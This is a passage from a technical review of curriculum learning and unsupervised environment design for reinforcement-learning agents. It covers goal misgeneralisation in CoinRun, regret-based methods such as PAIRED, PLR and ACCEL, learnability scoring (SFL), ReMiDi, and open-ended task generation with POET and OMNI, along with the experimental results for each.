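Which features vary also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared robot policies that each trained on eight tasks, using either one object in eight scenes or eight objects in one scene. The policies trained on varied scenes did 6.6 percentage points better on unseen scenes, while those trained on varied objects did 9.4 points better on unseen objects. Similarly, *DIVE* (2026) found that more varied training helped language models use unfamiliar tools, while more training of a similar kind mainly improved familiar routines.

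An agent can become skilled but learn the wrong goal if the wrong features of its training levels vary. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal it, because the coin is at the end of those levels too. Training on thousands of different layouts did not prevent the problem, but placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal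 Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested three maze games. Under domain randomisation, agents learned the intended goal only when enough training levels distinguished it from the wrong one, about 10% of levels in two games and 1% in the third. Curricula that favour high-regret levels usually needed fewer, because an agent with the wrong goal has high regret on those levels. But in a game with keys and chests, one such curriculum did worse than domain randomisation because its regret estimates were poor. The order of training can also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that preferences learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

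In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of variety separately. They built Banyan, a grid world in which the agent combines and transforms objects according to a hidden recipe. Banyan can vary the map layout, the objects in a recipe, or the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which. The training sets differed in variety, but all of them included recipes from one to six levels deep.

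Agents first trained on one set of tasks and then continued on a new set. Seth and colleagues measured how much of their ability carried over:

transfer gap = success rate at the start of the new set − success rate at the end of the old set

A gap of zero means that the agent starts the new tasks as well as it finished the old ones.

| What varied in the first set | Transfer gap with more variety | Effect of the new training on old tasks |
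|---|---|---|
| Map layouts | Closer to zero | Not visibly affected by variety |
| Objects in the recipe | Closer to zero | Not visibly affected by variety |
| Structure of the recipe | Closer to zero | Markedly better with more variety |

Seth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent has to learn. When only the map or objects are new, the agent can perform the same steps in the same order. A new structure requires a different order, so an agent that meets many structures has to learn more about how the steps fit together.

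More variety did not always close the gap. In a second domain, where the agent moves objects by bumping into them, increasing the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000 reduced the gap from about −0.95 to −0.5. The agent still lost a large part of its success rate when the tasks changed.

The results were less favourable when the tasks kept changing. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, each with up to 65,536 combinations of layout and recipe structure at the greatest depth. A little variety helped agents learn each new set, but a lot held them back. Their success rates on new tasks levelled off, even though they kept improving at old tasks they no longer practised. The same happened with larger networks, with other learning algorithms, and in Kinetix, a space of generated physics tasks. A more varied task space can therefore give an agent a better start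 on unfamiliar tasks but make it harder to keep learning new ones.

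## How should a curriculum choose the next tasks?

Most adaptive curricula give each candidate task a score and train the agent mainly on high-scoring tasks. The score usually estimates regret (how far the agent falls short of the best achievable return), learnability (p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the task) or learning progress (the recent change in p). Learnability has the best experimental support on tasks where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Regret comes with a guarantee about the agent's worst case, but the usual estimates of it are often high for tasks the agent has already solved. Unlike the other two scores, learning progress falls to zero whenever the agent stops improving on a task, but it takes many attempts to measure.

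### Environment design as a game

Dennis and colleagues describe unsupervised environment design as a game between a teacher, which sets the task generator's free parameters, and a student, the agent that learns to maximise its return on the resulting tasks. The teacher's objective determines the curriculum. If it values every task equally, the result is domain randomisation. If it rewards the teacher for low student returns, the teacher will favour impossible tasks, such as a maze with a walled-off goal, where the return is always zero.

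Regret avoids this problem. For a policy π on a task x, it is

Regret(π, x) = U(π*ₓ, x) − U(π, x)

where U is the expected return and π*ₓ is the best policy for that particular task. A walled-off maze has zero regret because even the best policy scores nothing there. A maze that the student already solves perfectly also has zero regret. A teacher that maximises regret therefore looks for tasks that are possible but that the student does badly on.

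This is a zero-sum game, since the teacher gains exactly what the student loses. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the student then has a minimax-regret policy:

π ∈ argmin over π of [ max over x of Regret(π, x) ]

No policy has a smaller worst-case regret than a minimax-regret policy. If that regret is 0.1, the agent comes within 0.1 of the best achievable return on every task the generator can produce, however rare. Domain randomisation does not guarantee this, because an agent can have a high average return and still fail completely on rare tasks.

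Dennis and colleagues also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable task if two conditions hold. First, there must be a single policy that can succeed on all of them. Second, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns within either group. If successes earn 0.6 to 1 and failures earn 0, the gap is 0.6 and the largest spread is 0.4, so the second condition holds. It doesn't hold for the maze reward of 1 − T/250, where T is the number of steps. An agent that arrives after 240 steps earns only 0.04, so the spread among successes is almost 1 and the gap to failure is almost 0.

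The guarantees hold only at equilibrium, and nobody has proved that training reaches it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) states this limit for its own methods. The teacher would also need to know the best policy for every task to calculate regret exactly, and a designer who had those policies would have much less need to train an agent. Practical methods therefore estimate regret.

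### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues' own method is PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). A teacher network builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls one at a time. The agent that the designers care about, called the protagonist, attempts the maze several times, and so does a second agent called the antagonist. The estimate is

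regret ≈ best return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist

The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. If the maze has no route to the goal, both agents score zero, so the teacher gets no reward.

Because quick solutions earn more, the teacher has an incentive to propose the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 150. Under the maze reward above, the estimated regrets are 0.9 and 0.4, so the teacher earns more by proposing the easier maze. Once the protagonist can solve it, the teacher has to propose a harder one.

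Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by hand. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, agents trained against a return-minimising teacher in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation in none. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups in none. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts each, so the differences are clear but the exact percentages are rough.

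For PAIRED, the proof also requires that the teacher and the antagonist together respond to the protagonist as well as possible. A weak antagonist breaks this condition. If it cannot solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret of that maze is zero and the teacher gets no reward for proposing it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues observed a different failure in a car-racing simulator. The teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks gradually became simpler, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple ones.

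### Replaying and editing tasks

Prioritised level replay (PLR) leaves the generator alone and decides which of its tasks the agent should play again. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) calls this the opposite of PAIRED's approach, because it selects tasks where PAIRED constructs them. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the method. Before each episode, the program either draws a new task or replays an old one. After the episode, it scores the task by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates. It then ranks all the stored tasks by score and replays task i with probability

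P(i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) ÷ Σⱼ(1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ(c − Cⱼ)

The first term favours high scores, and a smaller β makes the preference stronger. In the second term, c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode in which the agent last played task i, so a task becomes more likely to be chosen the longer it goes unplayed. This matters because an old score was measured on an earlier version of the agent. With β and ρ both set to 0.1, the values used for the Procgen games, the top-ranked task gets about 90% of replays until its score or another task's score changes.

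Curricula use value errors to choose tasks because these errors should be largest at the edge of the agent's ability. If the agent solves a task only sometimes, the return keeps differing from the network's estimate. Every attempt at a task far beyond the agent earns zero, so the network learns to predict zero and the error disappears.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Averaged over the 16 games, the return on unseen levels was 28% higher with PLR than with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in ten games. The gain required both terms of the formula.

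A large value error is not the same as high regret, because an unexpectedly bad attempt also produces one. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the score with two estimates of regret:

- **Positive value loss (PVL):** the average over timesteps of max(Âₜ, 0), which counts only the moments when things went better than expected.
- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):** the average over timesteps of R_max − V(sₜ), where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on the task and V(sₜ) is its current value estimate.

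Their version, robust PLR, also changes which tasks the agent learns from. The agent plays new random tasks only so that the program can score them, and its network learns only from replayed tasks. This change is based on a theorem about mixing a regret-maximising teacher with a random one. If a fraction q of the training tasks are random and returns range over a width B, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by as much as 2qB. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the tasks random, that bound is 1, which is already the largest regret possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

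Robust PLR significantly outperformed ordinary PLR on 20 replicas of Formula One tracks, with half as many gradient updates. In mazes, both versions of PLR did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. Selecting from random tasks can thus work better than using a trained teacher, at least where random generation sometimes produces good tasks.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which reduces this dependence on luck by making small random edits to high-regret tasks, such as adding a wall to a maze. The agent tries each edited task, and the program stores the task if its estimated regret is high enough. Over many rounds, simple tasks can grow into complicated ones. ACCEL has the same guarantee at equilibrium as robust PLR. It trains a single agent on one desktop graphics processor, whereas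 POET, an earlier method that also evolves tasks, needs a population of agents.

### Learnability and learning progress

Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, introduced, does not estimate regret. Like XLand's three-test filter, it tries out random tasks before the agent trains on them. In a robot-navigation domain the procedure was:

1. Generate 5,000 random tasks.
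2. Let the agent play each one for 2,000 steps without updating its network, and record its success rate p.
3. Keep the 100 tasks with the highest p(1 − p).
4. Train on tasks drawn from these 100 for 50 updates, then start again.

The score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task, is a rough measure of expected improvement. The agent has a successful attempt to learn from with probability p, and its success rate can rise by at most 1 − p. In a separate maze domain, half of each training batch consisted of new random tasks.

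Learning progress measures improvement more directly:

learning progress on task i = | pᵢ(recent attempts) − pᵢ(earlier attempts) |

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, the best-known method of this type, measures learning progress by the slope of the agent's recent scores on a task, whether upward or downward. A program cannot calculate that slope the first time the agent meets a task. In a space of 10^55 mazes, almost no maze comes up twice, so the designer has to keep a fixed pool of tasks, group similar tasks, or measure progress on a separate set of tests.

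### Four tasks under three rules

The scores differ most clearly on a task with hidden information. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and that the generator produces these four tasks:

| Task | Success rate, earlier → now | True regret | Learnability | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor, always solved | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze with a walled-off goal | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
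| Ordinary maze, half-solved | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Fork with the goal on a hidden side | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The fork comes in two versions, with the goal on the left or on the right, and they look identical to the agent. The best policy for each version turns toward the goal and earns 1, so an agent that turns each way half the time has a regret of 0.5 on both. More training cannot help, because turning left more often improves the result on one version and worsens it by the same amount on the other.

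All three rules exclude the corridor and the walled-off maze. Regret and learnability each give the ordinary maze and the fork equal scores, although the agent can learn only from the maze. Suppose practice on the maze has recently raised the agent's success rate there from 0.85 to 0.9. The maze now has a regret of 0.1, a learnability of 0.09 and a learning progress of 0.05, while the fork's regret stays at 0.5 and its learnability at 0.25, however long the agent practises. A curriculum would devote 83% of its episodes to the fork if it sampled in proportion to regret, 74% if it sampled in proportion to learnability, and none if it sampled by true learning progress.

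The agent's regret at the fork depends on how the designer defines a task. If a single task placed the goal on a random side in every episode, even the best policy would succeed only half the time, so the agent's regret would be zero. The task's learnability, p(1 − p), would still be 0.25, because it measures how much the results vary, whatever the cause.

Regret is the better measure for a fifth kind of task, a solvable maze that the agent has never solved. The maze's true regret is 1, while its learnability and learning progress are both zero. But the usual estimates of regret can miss it too. MaxMC assigns it no regret because R_max is still zero, and PAIRED finds it only if the antagonist can solve it.

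### Do the usual regret estimates find useful tasks?

Rutherford and colleagues tested PVL and MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot must reach a goal among obstacles using only distance readings from its surroundings. Using their best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random tasks spread evenly over ten bands of the agent's success rate. MaxMC scores did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that many tasks the agent solved reliably scored as highly as tasks it solved about half the time.

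They suspect poor value estimates. For example, an agent may always solve a particular maze for a return of 1. Its value estimate should be close to 1, but it may predict 0.7 because its limited view doesn't let it tell this maze from harder ones. MaxMC then assigns the maze a regret of 0.3, however often the agent solves it.

The tasks that each method had stored for training show the same problem. Averaged over training, they had these properties:

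| Method | Success rate | Learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| SFL | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The random tasks that SFL selected from also had an average learnability of only 0.01. By this measure, the tasks chosen by PLR and ACCEL were hardly better than random.

To compare the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable tasks, found those on which each agent did worst, and reran the agent on them to get an unbiased success rate. In single-agent JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success over the whole set, but SFL did better on the worst tasks. The same was true of mazes in Minigrid, a simple grid world, where most methods also did about equally well on hand-designed tests. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation in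 *XLand-MiniGrid*. In JaxNav with four robots, SFL clearly beat domain randomisation, but PLR and ACCEL did not. The four-robot comparison somewhat favoured SFL, because every method got the same number of updates even though an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18.

Two further experiments suggest that the problem is the regret estimates rather than the idea of maximising regret. In the first, the researchers restricted the generator to solvable tasks and scored them by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret when the reward is mostly for success. This matched SFL in single-agent JaxNav, but the same score did badly when unsolvable tasks were included, because it favoured them. In the second, they changed only the score used by PLR and ACCEL, from MaxMC to learnability, and performance improved.

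The exact shape of the learnability score matters less. Giving an equal score to every task that the agent solves only some of the time still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in *XLand-MiniGrid*, though by less than SFL did. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out tasks that the agent always or never solves. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly better than the standard one, which peaks at 0.5.

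Obando-Ceron and colleagues later found a similar mismatch in Kinetix, where PLR gave high priority to tasks with low learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses the learnability score to choose which existing environment a language model should rewrite. Its agent's average return in the survival game Craftax was 17% higher than the strongest alternative's, though this reflects the whole system and not the score alone.

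### When even true regret stops learning

Better estimates would not solve the problem of the hidden fork, which Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. An ideal regret-maximising teacher trains the agent only on the tasks with the highest regret. In the four-task example, the ordinary maze's regret drops below the fork's as soon as the agent's success rate in the maze passes one half. From then on the teacher proposes only forks, and the agent never masters the maze. Its policy still satisfies the minimax-regret guarantee, because its worst-case regret is 0.5, the lowest possible, whether it solves 51% of ordinary mazes or all of them.

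Their remedy is to play the regret game in rounds:

1. Train the teacher and the agent until the worst-case regret stops falling.
2. Remove the tasks that the teacher was proposing, and fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on them.
3. Play the game again with the remaining tasks, and repeat until no tasks are left.

In the example, the first round ends with the forks. The second round excludes them, so the teacher has to propose the maze, and the agent can finish learning it. Beukman and colleagues prove that no round changes the regret on tasks from earlier rounds or increases the worst-case regret on the others. They call the resulting policy Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and their algorithm for finding it is called ReMiDi.

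In one experiment, the generator could produce ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones that hid which side the goal was on. The reward in a T-maze was +1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing averaged 0, a regret of 1. Regret on an ordinary maze was at most 0.9. Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to training on ordinary mazes and solved more of the held-out ones.

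A game with 64 levers gave an even clearer result. In some tasks the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess for ten times the reward or penalty. Agents trained with the two methods guessed equally well when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, the ReMiDi agent always chose correctly, but the robust PLR agent was still effectively guessing, because it had almost never trained on such tasks. In simulated robot walking, some tasks required an arbitrary action that the robot could not observe. The four-legged robot's average return was 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR.

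Beukman and colleagues designed all these tests to contain regret that no agent could remove. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every task and partly because rough estimates of regret keep a teacher from concentrating on so few tasks. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observation sequences can occur on which tasks. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small domains, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

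SFL has the same problem, because a hidden fork has the maximum possible learnability. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, but the fork meets both conditions. Each version always has its goal in the same place, and the uncertainty comes only from what the agent can't see.

### The cost of measuring each score

Learning progress is the natural remedy for hidden forks, but it is the difference between two noisy success rates. With n attempts in each period and a success rate near one half, its standard error is about √(0.5/n). Ten attempts per period give an error of 0.22, more than twice the real improvement of 0.1 on the half-solved maze. The score is the absolute value of the difference, so noise raises it even when the agent isn't improving. On average the fork would score 0.18 and the maze 0.19, which barely distinguishes them. With 200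 attempts per period the scores would be about 0.04 and 0.10, but that requires 400 attempts at every task.

This may help explain why *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* did little better than uniform sampling when Jiang and colleagues tested it in the original PLR experiments. Across the same Procgen games, it reached 103% of uniform sampling's test return, while PLR reached 128%. It did well on CoinRun, but on the shooting game StarPilot its return was only 19.8, compared with 26.8 for uniform sampling. The experiments covered only one way of measuring progress on one benchmark, so other versions might do better.

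Learnability needs only one measurement, but selecting the top scorers from a large pool magnifies errors. A pool might contain 4,000 tasks that the agent solves 95% of the time and 100 that it solves half the time. If the agent attempts each task four times, about 54 of the easy tasks and 38 of the half-solved ones would by chance show exactly two successes, which gives the highest possible score, so most of the top-scoring tasks would be easy. With 16 attempts each, about 79 of the half-solved tasks but almost none of the easy ones would have between six and ten successes.

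The extra attempts take little time if the simulator is fast. SFL can run thousands of tasks in parallel on a graphics processor and does not update the network while testing them. In Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues measured 2.2 seconds for choosing tasks and 35 seconds for the training that followed. Training in single-agent JaxNav took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR, which plays new tasks without learning from them. With a slow simulator or a physical robot, testing thousands of tasks before each stage of training could take more time than it saves.

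PLR's main practical advantage is that it computes scores from episodes the agent plays anyway. It also protects somewhat against forgetting, because the second term of its formula brings old tasks back and MaxMC uses the agent's best return on each task. If the agent completely forgets a task it once solved, R_max is still 1 while the value estimate falls towards 0, so the task's score rises sharply the next time the agent plays it. Learnability may not reveal this loss, because it is zero both before and after the success rate falls from 1 to 0. The loss shows up only if the program tests a similar task while the agent can still sometimes solve it.

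Finally, learnability does not reflect how quickly an agent solves a task. Under the maze reward, an agent that always takes 100 steps when 50 would do has a regret of 0.2 but a learnability of zero. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return instead when rewards are graded, but here the variance is also zero because the agent always takes the same number of steps.

### Choosing goals and worlds together

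Most of these experiments keep the goal fixed and change only the layout. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, apply UED to both at once with a method called ATLAS. They write each goal as a reward machine, a small diagram of the steps the agent has to complete, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. If a program chooses goals and layouts independently, most pairs are impossible. For example, the goal might be to open a red door in a layout with no doors.

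The agents trained on goals of one to five steps in layouts of up to six rooms. The agent trained with domain randomisation solved almost nothing. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better and reached similar final scores on 150 hand-designed problems, but ACCEL learned faster at first and was more reliable on the hardest problems. ACCEL could edit the goal as well as the layout, and could reuse partial progress. If the agent completed two steps of a four-step goal, one edit turned those two steps into an easier problem, and another created a problem that started where the agent had stopped. A version of ACCEL that began with only one room, one object and one-step goals also did well.

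Regret-based selection gave a much larger advantage here than in JaxNav, probably because useful random tasks were so rare. This rarity would also be a problem for SFL, since if only one random pair in 1,000 is useful, testing 5,000 will find about five. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that random generation may become impractical in very large task spaces. One way around this is to edit tasks already found to be useful.

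### Using a known order of difficulty

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, make use of the fact that designers often know which changes make a task harder. Their method, PATH, arranges tasks in a graph in which each link leads to a slightly harder task, for instance the same maze with one more obstacle. Training has two phases:

- **Random phase:** The agent follows many random paths through the graph. It moves to a harder task once its average return passes a threshold, and abandons a path after too many unsuccessful tries.
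- **Active phase:** After a set number of paths have ended, the program gives more training to tasks with high PVL. When the agent masters one of them, several new paths start from there.

The random phase comes first because almost every task has high regret early in training, so the scores are little help in deciding where to concentrate. Later, random paths mostly lead back to familiar tasks. Like PATH, ACCEL makes tasks harder by editing them, but it can edit a task before the agent has mastered it, while PATH waits until the agent has.

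Liu and Chen report better robustness and generalisation than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in Minigrid and in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The benefit depends on getting the order right. If adding an obstacle makes a maze easier, or if two skills do not build on each other, waiting for mastery may only waste time. The active phase also shares PVL's weakness. A task with a hidden fork could keep a high score in that phase because the agent does better than expected half the time, although the random phase would drop the task.

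### Choosing tasks on a small budget

PLR, ACCEL and SFL all assume that the program can try out a very large number of tasks. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, consider a teacher that can create only a limited number of tasks for each student. Their method, SHED, describes the student by its scores on a fixed set of evaluation tasks. The teacher sees these scores, creates a training task, lets the student practise on it for a fixed number of steps, and then measures the scores again. Its reward is

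Σᵢ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η · cv

where pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the scores on evaluation task i before and after practice. The first part is learning progress, measured on the evaluation tasks and not on the training task itself. A hidden fork therefore earns the teacher nothing unless practising it helps elsewhere. The second part penalises uneven improvement, with cv equal to the standard deviation of the changes divided by their average, and η setting the size of the penalty. If two scores both rise by 0.1, cv is 0. If one rises by 0.2 and the other stays the same, the total progress is equal but cv is 1.41.

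Each experience the teacher learns from requires a whole period of student training, so Li and colleagues also train a generative model to predict how a student's scores will change, and use its predictions as extra data. In a lunar-landing game, BipedalWalker and mazes, SHED outperformed the baselines, including domain randomisation, PAIRED and ACCEL, with fewer interactions between teacher and student. However, the teacher first has to learn from a series of students, so it yields savings only if it then trains several more.

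The reward may also become unreliable as the student approaches a plateau, because cv divides by the average change, which is then close to zero. If one score rises by 0.02 and another falls by 0.01, cv is 4.2, three times as large as in the uneven example above, even though both changes could easily be noise. The penalty can then outweigh the little progress that remains.

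## Can new tasks be generated without running out?

A curriculum can choose only from the tasks its generator produces. Many generators can keep producing new tasks almost forever, but they soon run out of new kinds of challenge, and an agent that has mastered the existing kinds has little left to learn. Systems that generate their own terrain have kept producing new challenges through long runs, and language models can now write entire new tasks as code. The simulator still limits what such tasks can contain, and the runs so far are too short to show how long the supply would last.

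### Instances and kinds of challenge

The maze generator described earlier can produce a practically endless supply of layouts, but one short procedure solves every solvable layout: the agent moves to a neighbouring tile it hasn't visited, or goes back one tile if there is none. An agent that has learned this procedure can still get faster, but it has no other skill to learn. Larger mazes would require a longer memory, but only a new element, such as a locked door, would require a new skill.

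The same limit can be hard to notice when the number of tasks is very large. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which generates research tasks for AI agents. For example, an agent might have to write a new training objective for image classifiers and try it on two sets of images. DiscoGen then tests the agent's code on a third set that the agent has not seen.

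DiscoGen can generate 99.3 billion tasks across 14 fields of machine learning, but 97.4 billion of them come from one field, reinforcement learning with several agents. That field has the most datasets, and each dataset can be used for practice, for the final test or not at all, so every extra dataset roughly triples the number of tasks. By the paper's formula, removing one of the field's 17 datasets would eliminate about 65 billion tasks. Goldie and colleagues recommend giving the fields equal weight when sampling.

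The researchers also tested whether more tasks lead to better agents. A language model rewrote a research agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers compared the resulting agents on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. On new tasks from familiar fields, the agent tuned on 30 tasks scored 1067, compared with 965 for the one tuned on a single task. In fields left out of the tuning, the scores were 1024 and 983, with overlapping margins of error. Variety therefore helped, but 30 tasks across several fields were enough to get this benefit, and the evidence for unfamiliar fields is weaker.

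### POET: terrains and walkers that develop together

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at a program that keeps inventing challenges and solving them. They tested POET on a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross terrain, which can be rough and can contain gaps, stumps and steps. The robot gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

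POET keeps up to 20 terrains active and pairs each one with its own agent. It starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes, such as wider gaps, to terrains whose agents score at least 200. A new terrain enters the pool only if its first agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes terrains that are hopeless or trivial. POET gives priority to terrains that differ most from earlier ones. When the pool is full, the oldest terrain leaves.
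2. It trains each agent on its own terrain with evolution strategies, a method that tries 512 slightly altered copies of a network and moves the weights towards the copies that score best.
3. At intervals, it tries every agent on the other terrains. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The third step, transfer, can help when an agent has settled into a poor habit. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new terrain with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and step over them. At iteration 1,175, a copy of this upright walker returned to the flat ground and replaced the crouching agent. After another 3,000 iterations of training there, the upright walker scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent after the same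 amount of training.

When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the terrains they classed as extremely challenging. These had stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as the standard hard version of the task.

New agents trained directly on three terrains that POET had invented and solved reached best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 in five attempts at each, far below the 230 needed to count as solving them. The agents typically walked up to the first serious obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. A second comparison used a simple curriculum that started from flat ground and gradually increased the difficulty towards that of a chosen terrain. With as much training as POET had used, agents on this curriculum could often solve the easiest class of terrain but not the two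 harder classes.

These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the targets were terrains that POET had already solved. POET can't be directed toward a particular terrain, and it might never produce one that a designer needs. The experiments do show that an indirect route can lead to skills that direct training misses.

### How long did the inventions continue?

The original POET described a terrain by a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps. It could increase these numbers but could not invent a new type of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and gives the height of the ground there. Random changes can add units and connections to this network, so the landscapes can become more intricate, and in principle the network can describe any landscape.

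This created a new problem, because there is no obvious way to measure how different two arbitrary terrains are. Enhanced POET compares them by how the agents rank on each. It tests every current and past agent on a terrain, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and ranks the agents on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The difference between two terrains is the distance between their lists of ranks.

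For example, five agents might get the ranks −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 on one terrain. If a second terrain puts them in the same order, its distance from the first is 0, however different the two look. If the best and worst agents swap places, the distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. An agent that walks with one leg raised might come last on flat ground, because it wastes energy, but first among high stumps. This measure comes close to separating new kinds of challenge from new instances of familiar ones, and it does not depend on anything specific to walking. On the original terrains, reaching the same variety and difficulty took 82% more computation with this measure than with the hand-made one.

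To measure continued invention, Wang and colleagues introduced the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A terrain adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It was neither too easy nor too hard when it appeared, judged against every agent from the run so far.
- An agent in the system eventually solved it.

In five runs of each version, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the terrains becoming harder, which meant agents needed more training before their terrains could produce new ones. They still expect the count to stop rising eventually, because a walking robot can cross only a limited range of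 terrains.

The count is less informative about the agents. Enhanced POET's agents tended to specialise in their own terrains, and a group of specialists leaves many terrains that none of them can cross easily. A single agent that could cross any passable terrain would stop the count from rising, even though it would be the most capable walker. A rising count is therefore good evidence that a system is still finding and solving new problems, but not that any single agent is becoming more general.

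### Agents with growing networks

Even with an unlimited supply of terrains, the agents' networks might eventually be too small to learn from them. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by letting the networks grow. Enhanced POET's agents had two hidden layers of 40 units throughout training. Their agents started with no hidden units, and random changes added units and connections over time.

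With the fixed network, the number of new terrains rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. It kept rising steadily with the best version that used growing networks, which transferred only groups of similar networks between terrains. A second growing version, which replaced the whole population on a terrain, slowed slightly. Versions with random transfer or no transfer did poorly.

Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks eventually lack the capacity for harder terrains, but their results cast some doubt on this. The best growing version generally had fewer units than the other methods, including the fixed network it outperformed, so its advantage can't come simply from size. It also used a different training method and tried far more agents, and its runs took about three times as long. They ran each method only twice, with a pool of 20 terrains, half as many as in the original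 Enhanced POET experiments. The comparison shows that the choice of agent and training method affects how long invention continues, but not that network size was the bottleneck.

### Using a language model to filter out trivial tasks

POET's search works in a domain where small changes to the terrain often produce useful new tasks. In a broader task space, a program can generate endless variations that an agent can learn but that teach it almost nothing. A curriculum based on learning progress does not exclude them, because the agent's success rate rises on each one.

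*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to filter tasks. The method first weights each task by the agent's learning progress. It then tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. It multiplies the weights of tasks the model labels boring by 0.001, so the agent almost never practises them.

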